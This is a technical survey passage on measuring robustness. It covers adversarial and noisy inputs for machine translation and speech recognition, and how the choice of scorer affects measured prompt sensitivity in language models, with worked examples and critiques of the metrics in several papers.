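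Translation models convert words into embeddings, so a norm can measure the size of a change inside the model. But most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any word, and a word's neighbours may have different meanings. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) tests an attack that replaces words only with one of their ten nearest neighbours. In the French for "Why do this?", the attack replaced "pourquoi" (why) with "interrogez" (interrogate).

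### The meaning-preserving criterion

Michel and colleagues proposed that an adversarial example for translation should preserve the meaning of the source sentence but destroy the meaning of the translation. Earlier attacks had mostly looked at the damage to the translation. If only that damage matters, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" is a valid attack.

Let x be the source sentence, x′ the altered one, y a human reference translation, and ŷ and ŷ′ the model's translations of x and x′. With a similarity score s between 0 and 1, the relative loss in translation quality is

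d = max { 0, 1 − s(y, ŷ′) / s(y, ŷ) }

and the success of the attack is

S = s(x, x′) + d

If S is above 1, the translation has lost a larger share of its similarity than the source has. In one example, misspelling three words of a French sentence about lawsuits reduced the English translation to "de plus." The source similarity was 0.81 and the translation's loss was 0.84, so S was 1.65.

The formula needs a similarity score that reflects meaning. To choose one, Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English references and model translations. Ratings ran from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, well-formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. The table shows how well three automatic measures correlated with the ratings.

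| Measure | What it compares | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Sequences of whole words, exact matches only | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | Aligned words, allowing for word endings and synonyms | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | Short sequences of characters | 0.586 | 0.497 |

chrF did best in both languages, although its lead over METEOR in English wasn't statistically significant. A third of the French pairs contained scrambled letters, which suits a measure based on characters. Even the highest correlation, 0.586, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the human ratings.

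They then used chrF to compare three attacks, each of which changed three words per sentence. These are the results for one French-to-English model.

| Attack | Source similarity | Loss in translation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 |
| Replace with a near neighbour | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |
| Swap letters within the word | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |

Replacing words freely damages the translation most, but it damages the source just as much. Only letter swaps had an average S above 1 for every model and language tested. chrF may overrate letter swaps, since the near-neighbour edits scored as closer to the source on METEOR in Czech and German.

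The type of change also matters for training. A model trained only on sentences with swapped letters lost 15.7% of its chrF score under letter-swap attacks, compared with 23.6% before this training, and translated clean text about as well as before. Training on free replacements instead made the model slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps (a 25.7% loss) and worse on clean text. Michel and colleagues attribute the drop on clean text to training pairs in which the reference translation no longer matches the altered source.

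### A correct translation that counts as a failure

chrF can be computed by hand for the sentence about the drug. The standard version ignores spaces, compares sequences of one to six characters and averages the six results.

| Edit to "The drug is now safe" | Meaning | chrF similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe | Reversed | 0.735 |
| The drug is nwo safe | Same | 0.681 |
| The drug is safe now | Same | 0.650 |

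The only edit that changes the meaning gets the highest similarity score. Suppose a model translates the original into French perfectly, as "Le médicament est maintenant sûr", and then receives the version with "not". The table compares what happens if the model translates the new sentence correctly with what happens if it repeats its old answer. The last column uses human ratings instead of chrF, assuming that people rate both the English pair and the French pair 1 out of 5 because the sentences share a topic but differ in meaning.

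| Translation of "The drug is not safe" | Correct? | Loss d, by chrF | S, by chrF | S, by human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le médicament n'est pas sûr | Yes | 0.527 | 1.26 | 1.0 |
| Le médicament est maintenant sûr | No | 0 | 0.74 | 0.2 |

With chrF, the correct translation counts as a successful attack, and the dangerous one makes the model look robust. Human ratings fix the first error, because S is no longer above 1. The second error remains because S measures the success of an attack under the constant-answer assumption, so it doesn't measure whether the model missed a real change.

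*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes PatInv, a method that tests for that second error. PatInv replaces a word with one of a different meaning, or removes a meaningful word or phrase, and reports a suspected error if the translation stays the same. It compares translations as strings, so it would catch the repeated translation above but miss "Le médicament est désormais sûr", which is just as wrong.

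A model can also look robust because it guesses the intended sentence. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) scrambled the word order of source sentences and found that models tended to translate the unscrambled sentence. Users want this kind of correction when the source contains a typing error, but it misrepresents a source whose odd word order is deliberate. The paper therefore treats robustness and faithfulness as competing goals whose priority depends on the application.

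### What became of the criterion

Later work on attacks still compares the change in the source with the change in the translation. *TransFool* (2023) counts an attack as successful if it at least halves the translation's BLEU score, then checks whether the successful examples are still fluent and close in meaning to the original. Its own examples passed this check, but those from two earlier attacks, kNN and Seq2Sick, did not, so their successes weren't valid. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) plotted source similarity against translation similarity under several measures and found low success rates against modern models.

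chrF has lost its place as the best available measure to learned ones such as COMET, a neural network that scores a translation given the source and a reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes it as consistently among the measures that agree best with human judgement. Learned measures handle rewording better, but they have blind spots of their own. In tests on Indian languages, *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that paraphrases and synonyms hardly moved COMET, as they should, but that it had limitations when edits altered the meaning or structure. *Remedy-R* (2025) found that COMET and similar measures sometimes give high scores to nonsense, or to a "translation" that merely copies the source.

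### Scoring robustness with a reference translation

Most robustness tests use random typing errors instead of attacks. The right answer is then the translation of what the writer meant to type, as in the corrupted-instance definition. One wrong letter can be enough to change a translation. *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) gives a Finnish sentence that a model translated as "It certainly seems very likely." After a single misspelling, the output was "It will probably darken quite probably."

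The simplest score is translation quality on the misspelled text, but this mixes robustness with general ability. Niu and colleagues divide it by quality on the clean text:

Robustness = quality(ŷ′, y) / quality(ŷ, y)

If misspellings lower one model's BLEU score from 40 to 38 and leave another's at 37, their robustness ratios are 0.95 and 1. The first model is still the better choice for misspelled text, so a tester needs the scores as well as the ratios. A ratio requires a measure with a meaningful zero, which many learned measures lack. *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) uses the difference instead for BLEURT, a learned measure.

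Niu and colleagues used the ratio to test BPE-Dropout, a training method that varies how the model splits words into pieces. English-to-German models trained with and without it both scored about 39.7 BLEU on clean news text. When each word had a 10% chance of being misspelled, the ordinary model kept 74% of its score and the BPE-Dropout model kept 84%. But BPE-Dropout brought no consistent improvement on real social media posts. Niu and colleagues suggest the training data may already have covered common natural misspellings.

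A ratio at one noise level measures the decline only at that level. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, misspell between 10% and 100% of the words, fit a straight line to the loss in COMET and report the line's slope. The slope is roughly the number of COMET points the model would lose if every word had an error. They give COMET the clean source, so it scores each translation against the intended sentence. The table shows English-to-French results for swapped letters.

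| Model | COMET on clean text | COMET slope |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS (one language pair) | 87.74 | −71.02 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 88.11 | −21.81 |
| Tower (a language model tuned for translation) | 88.79 | −18.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 |

The four models are about equally good on clean text, but their slopes differ by a factor of 16. None of the three open models was specially trained to handle noise. Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the gap, because M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, degraded nearly as much as OPUS, while an NLLB model of similar size held up well. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are more useful for showing what the slope can detect than for choosing a model now.

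In French-to-English translation with swapped letters, NLLB and GPT-3.5 also kept producing fluent English as the errors increased. A reader who can't see the source would get little warning that the translation was getting worse.

### Scoring robustness without a reference

Many texts have no reference translation, so Niu and colleagues also measure consistency, the similarity between the model's translations of the clean and the misspelled sentence. They score it as the harmonic mean of BLEU computed in both directions. They call consistency "sufficient but not necessary for robustness" because two different translations can both be good. A model that returns the same bad translation every time is perfectly consistent and also has a robustness ratio of 1.

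Within each language pair, consistency and the robustness ratio correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. The models compared differed only in how they split words during training, so the result may not hold for unrelated models. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022) therefore scores quality and consistency separately, and argues that consistency is useful when other software uses the translations.

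Peters and Martins compared three scores that need no reference translation, using social media posts that people had cleaned up by hand. The first two measure consistency, one with BLEU and one with COMET. The third, ΔQE, uses a model that estimates translation quality from the source alone. It subtracts the estimated quality of the noisy post's translation from that of the clean post's translation, judging both against the clean post. These are the German-to-English results.

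| Model | Consistency by BLEU (higher is better) | Consistency by COMET (higher is better) | ΔQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 75.4 | 88.44 | 4.04 |
| NLLB | 75.8 | 87.54 | 2.70 |
| Tower | 74.6 | 89.85 | 2.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.1 | 91.86 | 1.32 |

GPT-3.5 ranks first on every score, but the order of the other three models changes with each score. Tower is last by BLEU and second by the other two. Peters and Martins conclude that NLLB tends to preserve the wording and Tower the deeper content. If so, the BLEU version penalizes Tower for harmless rewording. ΔQE avoids this, but a model that translates the original and altered inputs equally poorly still gets a perfect score of zero.

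### Speech: a norm on the input, words in the output

A recording is a list of numbers, so a tester can again add a perturbation δ and measure its L2 norm. Engineers usually state its size relative to the speech x, as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ )

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, the noise's norm is a hundredth of the speech's. At 20 dB it is a tenth, and at 0 dB the two norms are equal.

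Many harmless changes to a recording still don't fit the formula. Multiplying a recording's amplitude by ten adds nine times the original signal, an SNR of about −19 dB, but the words stay the same as long as the sound doesn't distort. Slowing a recording down changes its length, so no δ exists. A different speaker's accent isn't something added to the original recording either. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) therefore defines robustness through meaning, much as Michel and colleagues did for text. A model is robust if its behaviour stays reliable while the content relevant to the task is unchanged.

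The standard output measure is the word error rate (WER), which compares the transcript with a reference:

WER = 100% · (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference

Word error rate (WER) has no upper limit, because a model can insert any number of words. If someone says "yes" and the model writes "yes I think so", the WER is 300%. If the model writes nothing, the WER is a third as high, at 100%, even though the model missed the only word.

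WER also gives every word equal weight. If a doctor says "give her fifteen milligrams now", transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty" is one error in five words, or 20%. Adding a harmless "the" before "fifteen" also gives 20%. An average can therefore hide a serious error, as it can when a segmentation mask misses a pedestrian.

### Adjusting for the difficulty of a perturbation

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) built *Speech Robust Bench*, a benchmark of 114 scenarios that include background noise, echo, accents, dinner parties, special effects and adversarial attacks. Their basic robustness metric is the rise in word error rate (WER) from clean speech to the scenario. Averaging these rises would let the hardest scenarios dominate, so they divide each rise by an estimate of how much the scenario degrades the sound. The estimate comes from two programs, DNSMOS and PESQ, which predict how people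 would rate the quality of a recording. An error on an almost clean recording therefore counts more than an error on a very noisy one.

The adjustment isn't applied to adversarial attacks because each attack is tailored to one model, so each model would get a different divisor. Selected results for English are below.

| Model | WER on clean speech | Average adjusted rise, ordinary scenarios | Rise under attacks on single recordings |
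|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 15.0 | 69.1 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 17.5 | 61.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 53.6 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 42.4 | 31.1 |

Whisper is the least accurate of the first three models on clean speech but the most robust in ordinary scenarios. Wav2Vec is by far the worst of the four in ordinary scenarios but the best under attack, so a single robustness score for both conditions would be misleading.

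One problem with the adjustment is that DNSMOS and PESQ give very different scores for changes in timing. For the mildest slowdown, the degradation score is 17.6 from DNSMOS and 85.7 from PESQ, on a scale that Shah and colleagues set to have a mean of 50. A 5-point rise in WER therefore becomes 28 when adjusted with the DNSMOS score and 6 with the PESQ score. Shah and colleagues average the two scores, which gives an adjusted rise of about 10.

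The choice of scale also affects the result. Quality ratings have no natural zero here, and Shah and colleagues rescale them to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The divisor is then 75 for a scenario one standard deviation above the mean and 25 for one that far below, so an error in the second, easier scenario counts three times as much. With a mean of 100 and the same standard deviation, it would count 1.7 times as much.

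Division can also magnify a single failure. On accented Spanish, Canary's WER rose by 205 points, from 3.2% to about 208%. The benchmark uses accented recordings selected for good sound quality, so the divisor was small and the adjusted rise was 700. This one category raises Canary's average from 24 to 120 and moves it from second to last among the six Spanish models.

Subtracting the clean WER favours models that already make many errors on clean speech, just as dividing by the clean error did for wind forecasts. The small Spanish Wav2Vec model has the lowest average rise in WER under attack, 21.9 points, compared with 39.4 for Whisper large-v2. But its WER on clean speech is 25.7%, compared with Whisper's 5.8%. Adding the clean figures back gives about 47.6% for Wav2Vec and 45.2% for Whisper, so Whisper makes slightly fewer errors under attack even though it ranks as less robust.

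Some newer evaluations make no such adjustment. *AHELM* (2025) reports plain WER on difficult recordings for models that process both audio and text, ranging from 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 82.2% for an early preview of GPT-4o Audio. These figures are easy to read but mix robustness with general transcription ability. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) plots character error rate against estimated background noise. The error rate rises in the noisiest recordings and stays fairly flat elsewhere, which a single average would hide.

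In some tests, an unchanged transcript indicates a problem. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) masks spoken numbers in recordings, so a model that still writes the right number must have relied on something other than the sound of the word. The test can be repeated with noise at 10 dB, which has little effect on overall WER. Reverberation is less suitable because the echo can carry part of the masked word into the audible part of the recording.

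## How much of the measured prompt sensitivity of language models comes from the scorer?

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's answers change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. Measuring it usually requires a scorer, a procedure for judging whether, or how far, an answer is correct. A scorer that rejects correct answers because of their wording can make a model look more sensitive than it is. In the most direct test so far, a better scorer removed most of the variation in accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, but many individual answers still switched between right and wrong.

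### Scores for a set of prompts

Let A₁ to Aₙ be a model's accuracy on a benchmark under n prompt templates, where a template is the fixed text around each question. The simplest score is the gap between the best and the worst template:

Spread = max Aᵢ − min Aᵢ

Researchers have compared models across prompt formats since at least 2023, when Melanie Sclar and colleagues published a study of formatting. Some later papers report the standard deviation of the accuracies across formats instead of the gap between the highest and lowest.

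PromptSensiScore (PSS), which Jingming Zhuo and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares prompts question by question. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give the formula as

PSS = average over questions of [ Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / number of pairs ]

where the sum covers every pair of prompts, and Y(p) is 1 if the answer to prompt p is correct and 0 if it isn't. They describe the score as running from 0 to 1, but it can reach 1 only with two prompts. With 12 prompts, the worst case is six right answers and six wrong ones, which makes 36 of the 66 pairs differ and gives a score of 0.55. Scores from different numbers of prompts are therefore not comparable.

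Accuracy spread and PSS can also disagree completely. Suppose that on a 100-question test, a model answers only questions 1 to 50 correctly under one template and only questions 51 to 100 correctly under another. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so the spread is 0, but every answer switches between right and wrong, so the PSS is 1.

Federico Errica and colleagues proposed two more scores in 2025, sensitivity and consistency. Alkaeed (2026) writes in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that these scores complement accuracy by helping developers find difficult questions and problematic classes.

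### One question under three scorers

Suppose three versions of the question "What is the capital of France?" produce the answers "Paris", "It is Paris" and "Lyon". Exact match accepts only the reference answer, "Paris". Embedding similarity compares the embeddings of the answer and the reference. A model judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer matches. The similarities below are invented but plausible, since Paris and Lyon are both French cities.

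| | Exact match | Embedding similarity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| "It is Paris" | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| "Lyon" | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| PSS for this question | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Exact match and the judge give the same PSS only because exact match makes two errors that cancel out. It scores "Paris" and "It is Paris" differently, although they mean the same thing, and it scores "It is Paris" and "Lyon" the same. A rigid scorer can therefore hide sensitivity as well as exaggerate it. Embedding similarity makes the wrong answer look like a small change. A cut-off of 0.75 would reproduce the judge's verdicts, but a cut-off of 0.6 would accept "Lyon" and one of 0.9 would reject "It is Paris".

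Real answers can be harder to classify. For *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues collected 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each. When asked which actor played Newman in *Seinfeld*, LLaMA 3.1 answered "Wayne Knight" to one wording and "Jerry Seinfeld co-star" to another. The second answer is true but isn't a name, so a strict judge would reject it, but a lenient one might accept it.

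In another example, a rewording of "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" replaced "At which city" with "At which geographical location", and the model answered "Sudan's confluence" instead of "Khartoum". The new question doesn't ask for a city, so the rewording didn't fully preserve the meaning, and the changed answer isn't due only to the model.

### Replacing the scorer

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) scored seven models both with rigid methods and with a judge. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o wrote 12 templates for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and 12 for each of the three open-ended ones. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a same-input baseline is largely unnecessary.

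For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method was log-likelihood scoring, which takes the answer option that the model gives the highest probability as the model's choice, without using any text the model writes. This can go wrong when a template asks for an answer such as "I have chosen option B". A model that follows the instruction starts with "I", so the probability of "B" as the first word is a poor guide to its choice.

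On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged across templates from 0.25, the chance level for four options, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, or 56 times smaller. The paper reports a range of 0.17 for the judged accuracies, but 12 values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The intended range is probably 0.017.

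Using the judge also reduced the standard deviation for older models, from 0.141 to 0.018 for Llama-2 and from 0.039 to 0.010 for an early Mistral model. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on recent models being more stable.

Hua and colleagues also ranked the models under each template and computed the average rank correlation between templates. A correlation of 1 means every template ranks the models in the same order. Log-likelihood scoring was available only for the four open models, so the fairest comparison is between the first two columns.

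| Benchmark | Rigid scorer | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | – | – | 0.81 |

The NarrativeQA comparison covers LLaMA-3.1 and the three commercial models. For this dataset, the paper's text gives the rigid scorer's correlation as 0.40 instead of 0.59.

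The judge made rankings more consistent on every benchmark where the rigid scorer did badly. But on GPQA the four open models still changed places often, with a correlation of only 0.50. The correlation of 0.90 for all seven models is weaker evidence of consistent rankings if the commercial models are clearly better than the open ones, because a template would then have to change scores a lot to move a model from one group past a model from the other. On ARC-Challenge, for example, every commercial model scored above 93% and every open one below 91%.

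Scoring can be repaired without a language model. MATH's rigid scorer uses algebra software to simplify expressions and check whether two answers are equivalent, and its rankings were as consistent as the judge's. NarrativeQA's rigid scorer counts shared words instead, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference is "50 years".

### Stable averages and unstable answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark answers against the references. The students marked 50 questions per benchmark, each with one model's answers under all 12 templates, and a majority vote settled each mark. The table shows how often the 12 answers to a question were all right or all wrong, and how well the students agreed with the judge. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

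| Benchmark | Same correctness under all 12 templates | Agreement with the judge (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% | 0.98 |
| OpenbookQA | 80% | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% | 0.98 |
| NarrativeQA | 66% | 0.67 |
| MATH | 68% | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 88% | 0.98 |

In Hua and colleagues' results, correctness depended considerably on the template, although they conclude that templates have minimal impact on it. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of the questions received both right and wrong answers depending on the template, and 48% did on GPQA. People marked these answers, so the judge can't be the cause. The high kappa values also support the judge on most benchmarks, although on NarrativeQA even the students agreed with one another only moderately (0.69). A few of the changes may be marking errors, and on MATH the templates also contained different worked examples, so wording wasn't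 the only difference.

Accuracy can stay almost constant across templates even when many individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the model answers 480 of them correctly with probability 0.5, independently for each question and template. The standard deviation of accuracy across templates is then √(480 · 0.25) / 1,000 ≈ 0.011, or about one percentage point. A small standard deviation is good evidence that a benchmark's average is repeatable, but it doesn't show that someone who rewords a single question will get the same answer.

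### The healthcare study

Alkaeed concludes that medical language models are highly sensitive to wording and calls their unpredictability unacceptable. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama3 and three medical models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset. It replaced medical terms with synonyms or changed the sentence structure, then measured how similar the responses were to the correct answer, what share of them were valid and how often the models followed formatting instructions.

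The reported drops range from about 2 to 8 percentage points across all models and measures, which is less than the paper's conclusion suggests. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and to 94.2% with new sentence structures. The conclusion describes similar figures as accuracy, but the paper's formula counts valid responses, and the paper notes that responses can vary in correctness.

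Embedding similarity may also understate the danger. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed a chronic lung disease, COPD, and its BERTScore, a similarity measure, was 0.97. After a change of vocabulary, the diagnosis was still correct but the answer used the wrong field names, and the score fell to 0.75. After a change of sentence structure, the model wrongly diagnosed fluid in the lungs, and the score was 0.67. The formatting error lowered the score by 0.22, and the wrong diagnosis scored only 0.08 below that. The wrong diagnosis still counts as "mild sensitivity" on the study's scale, which gives that label to scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Alkaeed acknowledges that such measures can miss negation and the stage of a disease, so a model may appear robust while getting an important detail wrong.

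Some of the measured sensitivity may also come from rewordings that change the meaning. The study's examples include replacing "fever" with "pyrexia", which means the same thing, but also replacing "auscultation", which is listening to the sounds of the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

### A classifier's slope applied to paraphrases

Liu and Chu avoid judging whole answers by measuring the probability of one token. They apply the classifier idea of multiplying a slope by the size of a perturbation. Each layer of a language model represents the prompt so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the next token is y, usually the letter of the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

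log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ G · (h₁ − h₀)

where G is the gradient of the log-probability at h₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most

‖G‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Liu and Chu computed this product for 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between the hidden states grew from nearly 0 to about 70, and the product grew too. They conclude that language models are sensitive because they push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier brings images of the same class together.

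The product bounds only the linear approximation of the change. Bounding the change itself would require the largest gradient anywhere between h₀ and h₁, which is the local Lipschitz constant that CLEVER tries to estimate. Liu and Chu drop the remainder of the expansion because the two prompts are close in meaning, but they attribute prompt sensitivity to the hidden states being far apart.

A model with only two possible tokens shows how much the scorer can affect measured prompt sensitivity. If h is the correct token's logit minus the other token's logit, then the correct token's log-probability is log π = −log(1 + e⁻ʰ).

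| Change in h | Gradient at the start | Gradient times distance | Actual change in log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4.9 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 | 0.00070 |
| 5 to −5 | 0.0067 | 0.067 | 5.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.993 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

The product is nearly right for the small step, but for the large step from 5 to −5, the actual change is about 75 times the product, which was supposed to be an upper bound. If we start from the other prompt, the product is twice the actual change. The expansion can describe a slight movement of a hidden state, but it is unreliable for paraphrases whose hidden states are far apart.

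The evidence that language models push similar prompts apart is also weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's features to length 1 before measuring distances, but they describe the language-model distance as a plain difference between hidden states. Multiplying every hidden state by ten would multiply that distance by ten without making two prompts any less alike. The distance also tracks meaning poorly. In most of their tests, typing errors moved the hidden state further than replacing words with equivalents did, which they attribute to typing errors splitting words into different tokens.

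They also tested causation by copying one prompt's hidden state into the model's run on the other prompt. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without copying. It fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. This shows that the copied state carries much of the effect of wording. But copying the state should make the outputs more alike in any case, so the test doesn't show that gradient times distance predicts sensitivity.

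Within each model series, the product did correlate with PSS, though a series contained only two or three models.

### What one token reveals about an answer

A difference of 2.49 in log-probability means that the correct letter is about 12 times more likely after one prompt than after the other, but the model's answers could still be the same. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which encourages a single-letter reply, while others end with the last option. Suppose the model starts with "B" 90% of the time after the first kind of template, but only 5% of the time after the second, where it usually writes "The answer is B" instead. The log-probability of "B" as the first token then differs by log(0.9/0.05) ≈ 2.9, although the model nearly always chooses B. Measuring one token therefore has the same weakness as log-likelihood scoring.

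For open-ended instructions, Liu and Chu use the last token of a reference response, which might be just a full stop. They acknowledge that using a single token is a limitation and plan to extend the analysis to answers of several tokens.

They also found that, in most models, templates accounted for more of the variation in the raw score of the correct letter's token than questions did. This doesn't show that templates affect the answer more, because a template that raises the scores of all four letters equally changes the correct letter's raw score without changing the order of the options.

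### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for changes that happen before an answer switches. They start from v, the log-odds of the correct token, and measure how it changes when they mask words in the question and options. For a set of words S, the interaction is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′)

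where S′ runs over all subsets of S, v(S′) is the log-odds with only those words visible, and |S| is the number of words. For "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, suppose v is 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with "green", 0.3 with "hand" and 2.0 with both. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.5, the part of the effect that appears only when the words occur together.

The metric, called Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), scales the interactions and keeps those above a threshold under at least one of two templates. For each of these, it computes

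|I(S) − I′(S)| / [ (|I(S)| + |I′(S)|) / 2 ]

where I and I′ are the interactions under the two templates, and then averages the results. In one example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" moved from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which gives 0.03. Another interaction moved from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which gives 2, the maximum. Every change of sign scores 2, however small the numbers.

The average score across 50 open models ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 when templates differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Even the best score is high, since it would correspond to every interaction growing or shrinking by a factor of about 4.5 if none changed sign. In the cases that Qin and colleagues examined in detail, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

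Scores were lower with instruction tuning, larger size, worked examples in the prompt and a dense architecture, in which every part of the network processes every token. These factors mainly stabilized interactions between small numbers of words, but interactions between many words remained unstable.

IPS correlates with how often answers change, so it measures something relevant. But it isn't clear that an unstable interaction is a fault if the answer stays correct. The metric also depends on how the model behaves on masked questions that nobody would ask, and on the log-odds of a single token. Computing it takes a lot of compute, because a question and its options with 13 words in total have 8,192 masked versions for each template. Merging words into phrases or leaving out unimportant ones reduces this number.

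The studies therefore measure different things on different models:

| Study | Models | What it scores | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Seven, including three commercial | Whole answers, with a judge | Small accuracy spread, but 27% of questions in the human check had mixed results |
| Alkaeed | Five, including three medical | Similarity, validity and format | Drops of about 2 to 8 points |
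| Liu and Chu | 11 with up to 4 billion parameters | Probability of one token | Average log-probability difference of 2.49 in one model |
| Qin and colleagues | 50 open models | Effects of word combinations on one token | Scores of 1.27 to 1.75 out of 2 |

None of the three 2026 studies bases its main results on a judge's reading of whole answers, so they don't refute Hua and colleagues' explanation. The results from 50 models suggest that small models without instruction tuning may also be more sensitive than the ones Hua and colleagues tested. The newest model in their comparison dates from April 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

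### Separate scores for decisions and probabilities

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis on input variations, defines one score for decisions and another for probabilities. The score for decisions is

R_class = average over x of [ 1 − max over x′ of 1{h(x) ≠ h(x′)} ]

where x′ is any allowed variation of the prompt x, and the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 otherwise. R_class is therefore the share of prompts whose decision survives every allowed variation. The function h includes both the model and the rule that turns its output into a decision. If the rule compares whole strings, changing "Paris" to "It is Paris" counts as a failure. If it extracts the name of the city, the decision is the same. The scorer is thus part of what R_class measures.

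The score for probabilities, R_stab, needs no such rule. It takes a fixed answer to the original prompt, usually the model's own, and feeds it to the model one token at a time after both x and x′. At each step it compares the two sets of next-token probabilities:

R_stab = average over x of [ 1 − max over x′ of (1/T) Σ JS(pₜ, p′ₜ) ]

Here T is the number of tokens, pₜ and p′ₜ are the probabilities at step t, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between 0 and 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms.

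Using the same answer for both prompts isolates the effect of the prompt, but it can hide a complete reversal of the model's answer. Suppose a rewording changes the first token from "Yes" to "No" with certainty, and the rest of a 100-token answer depends only on that first token. The divergence is 1 at the first step and 0 at the other 99, because the method feeds "Yes" to the model in both cases. R_stab is then 0.99, even though the model would give the opposite answer to the reworded prompt. Maloyan notes that the score depends on the chosen answer and procedure, so comparisons between models must keep both fixed.

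Both scores depend on the worst variation found, so testing only some of the possible rewordings can overstate robustness, as a weak attack does for an image classifier.

### Errors and sensitivity in the judge

A judge also makes errors, which can distort measures of per-question stability more than average accuracy. Suppose a model answers every question correctly under 12 templates, and the judge wrongly rejects a random 2% of the answers. On 1,000 questions, this adds a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy under each template. But the chance that all 12 answers to a question are judged correctly is 0.98¹² ≈ 0.78, so about 22% of stable questions look unstable. A judge that is good enough for comparing average accuracy may therefore be too unreliable for measuring PSS or counting changed answers.

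Scoring errors distort averages more when they depend on the template. If the judge rejects 1% of correct answers in one format and 5% in another, the measured accuracy can differ by up to four points even though the model is equally accurate in both. A judge that accepted every answer would reduce the measured sensitivity to zero, so a small spread alone doesn't show that the judge is accurate. People need to check a sample of its verdicts under every template, as they did in the study by Hua and colleagues.

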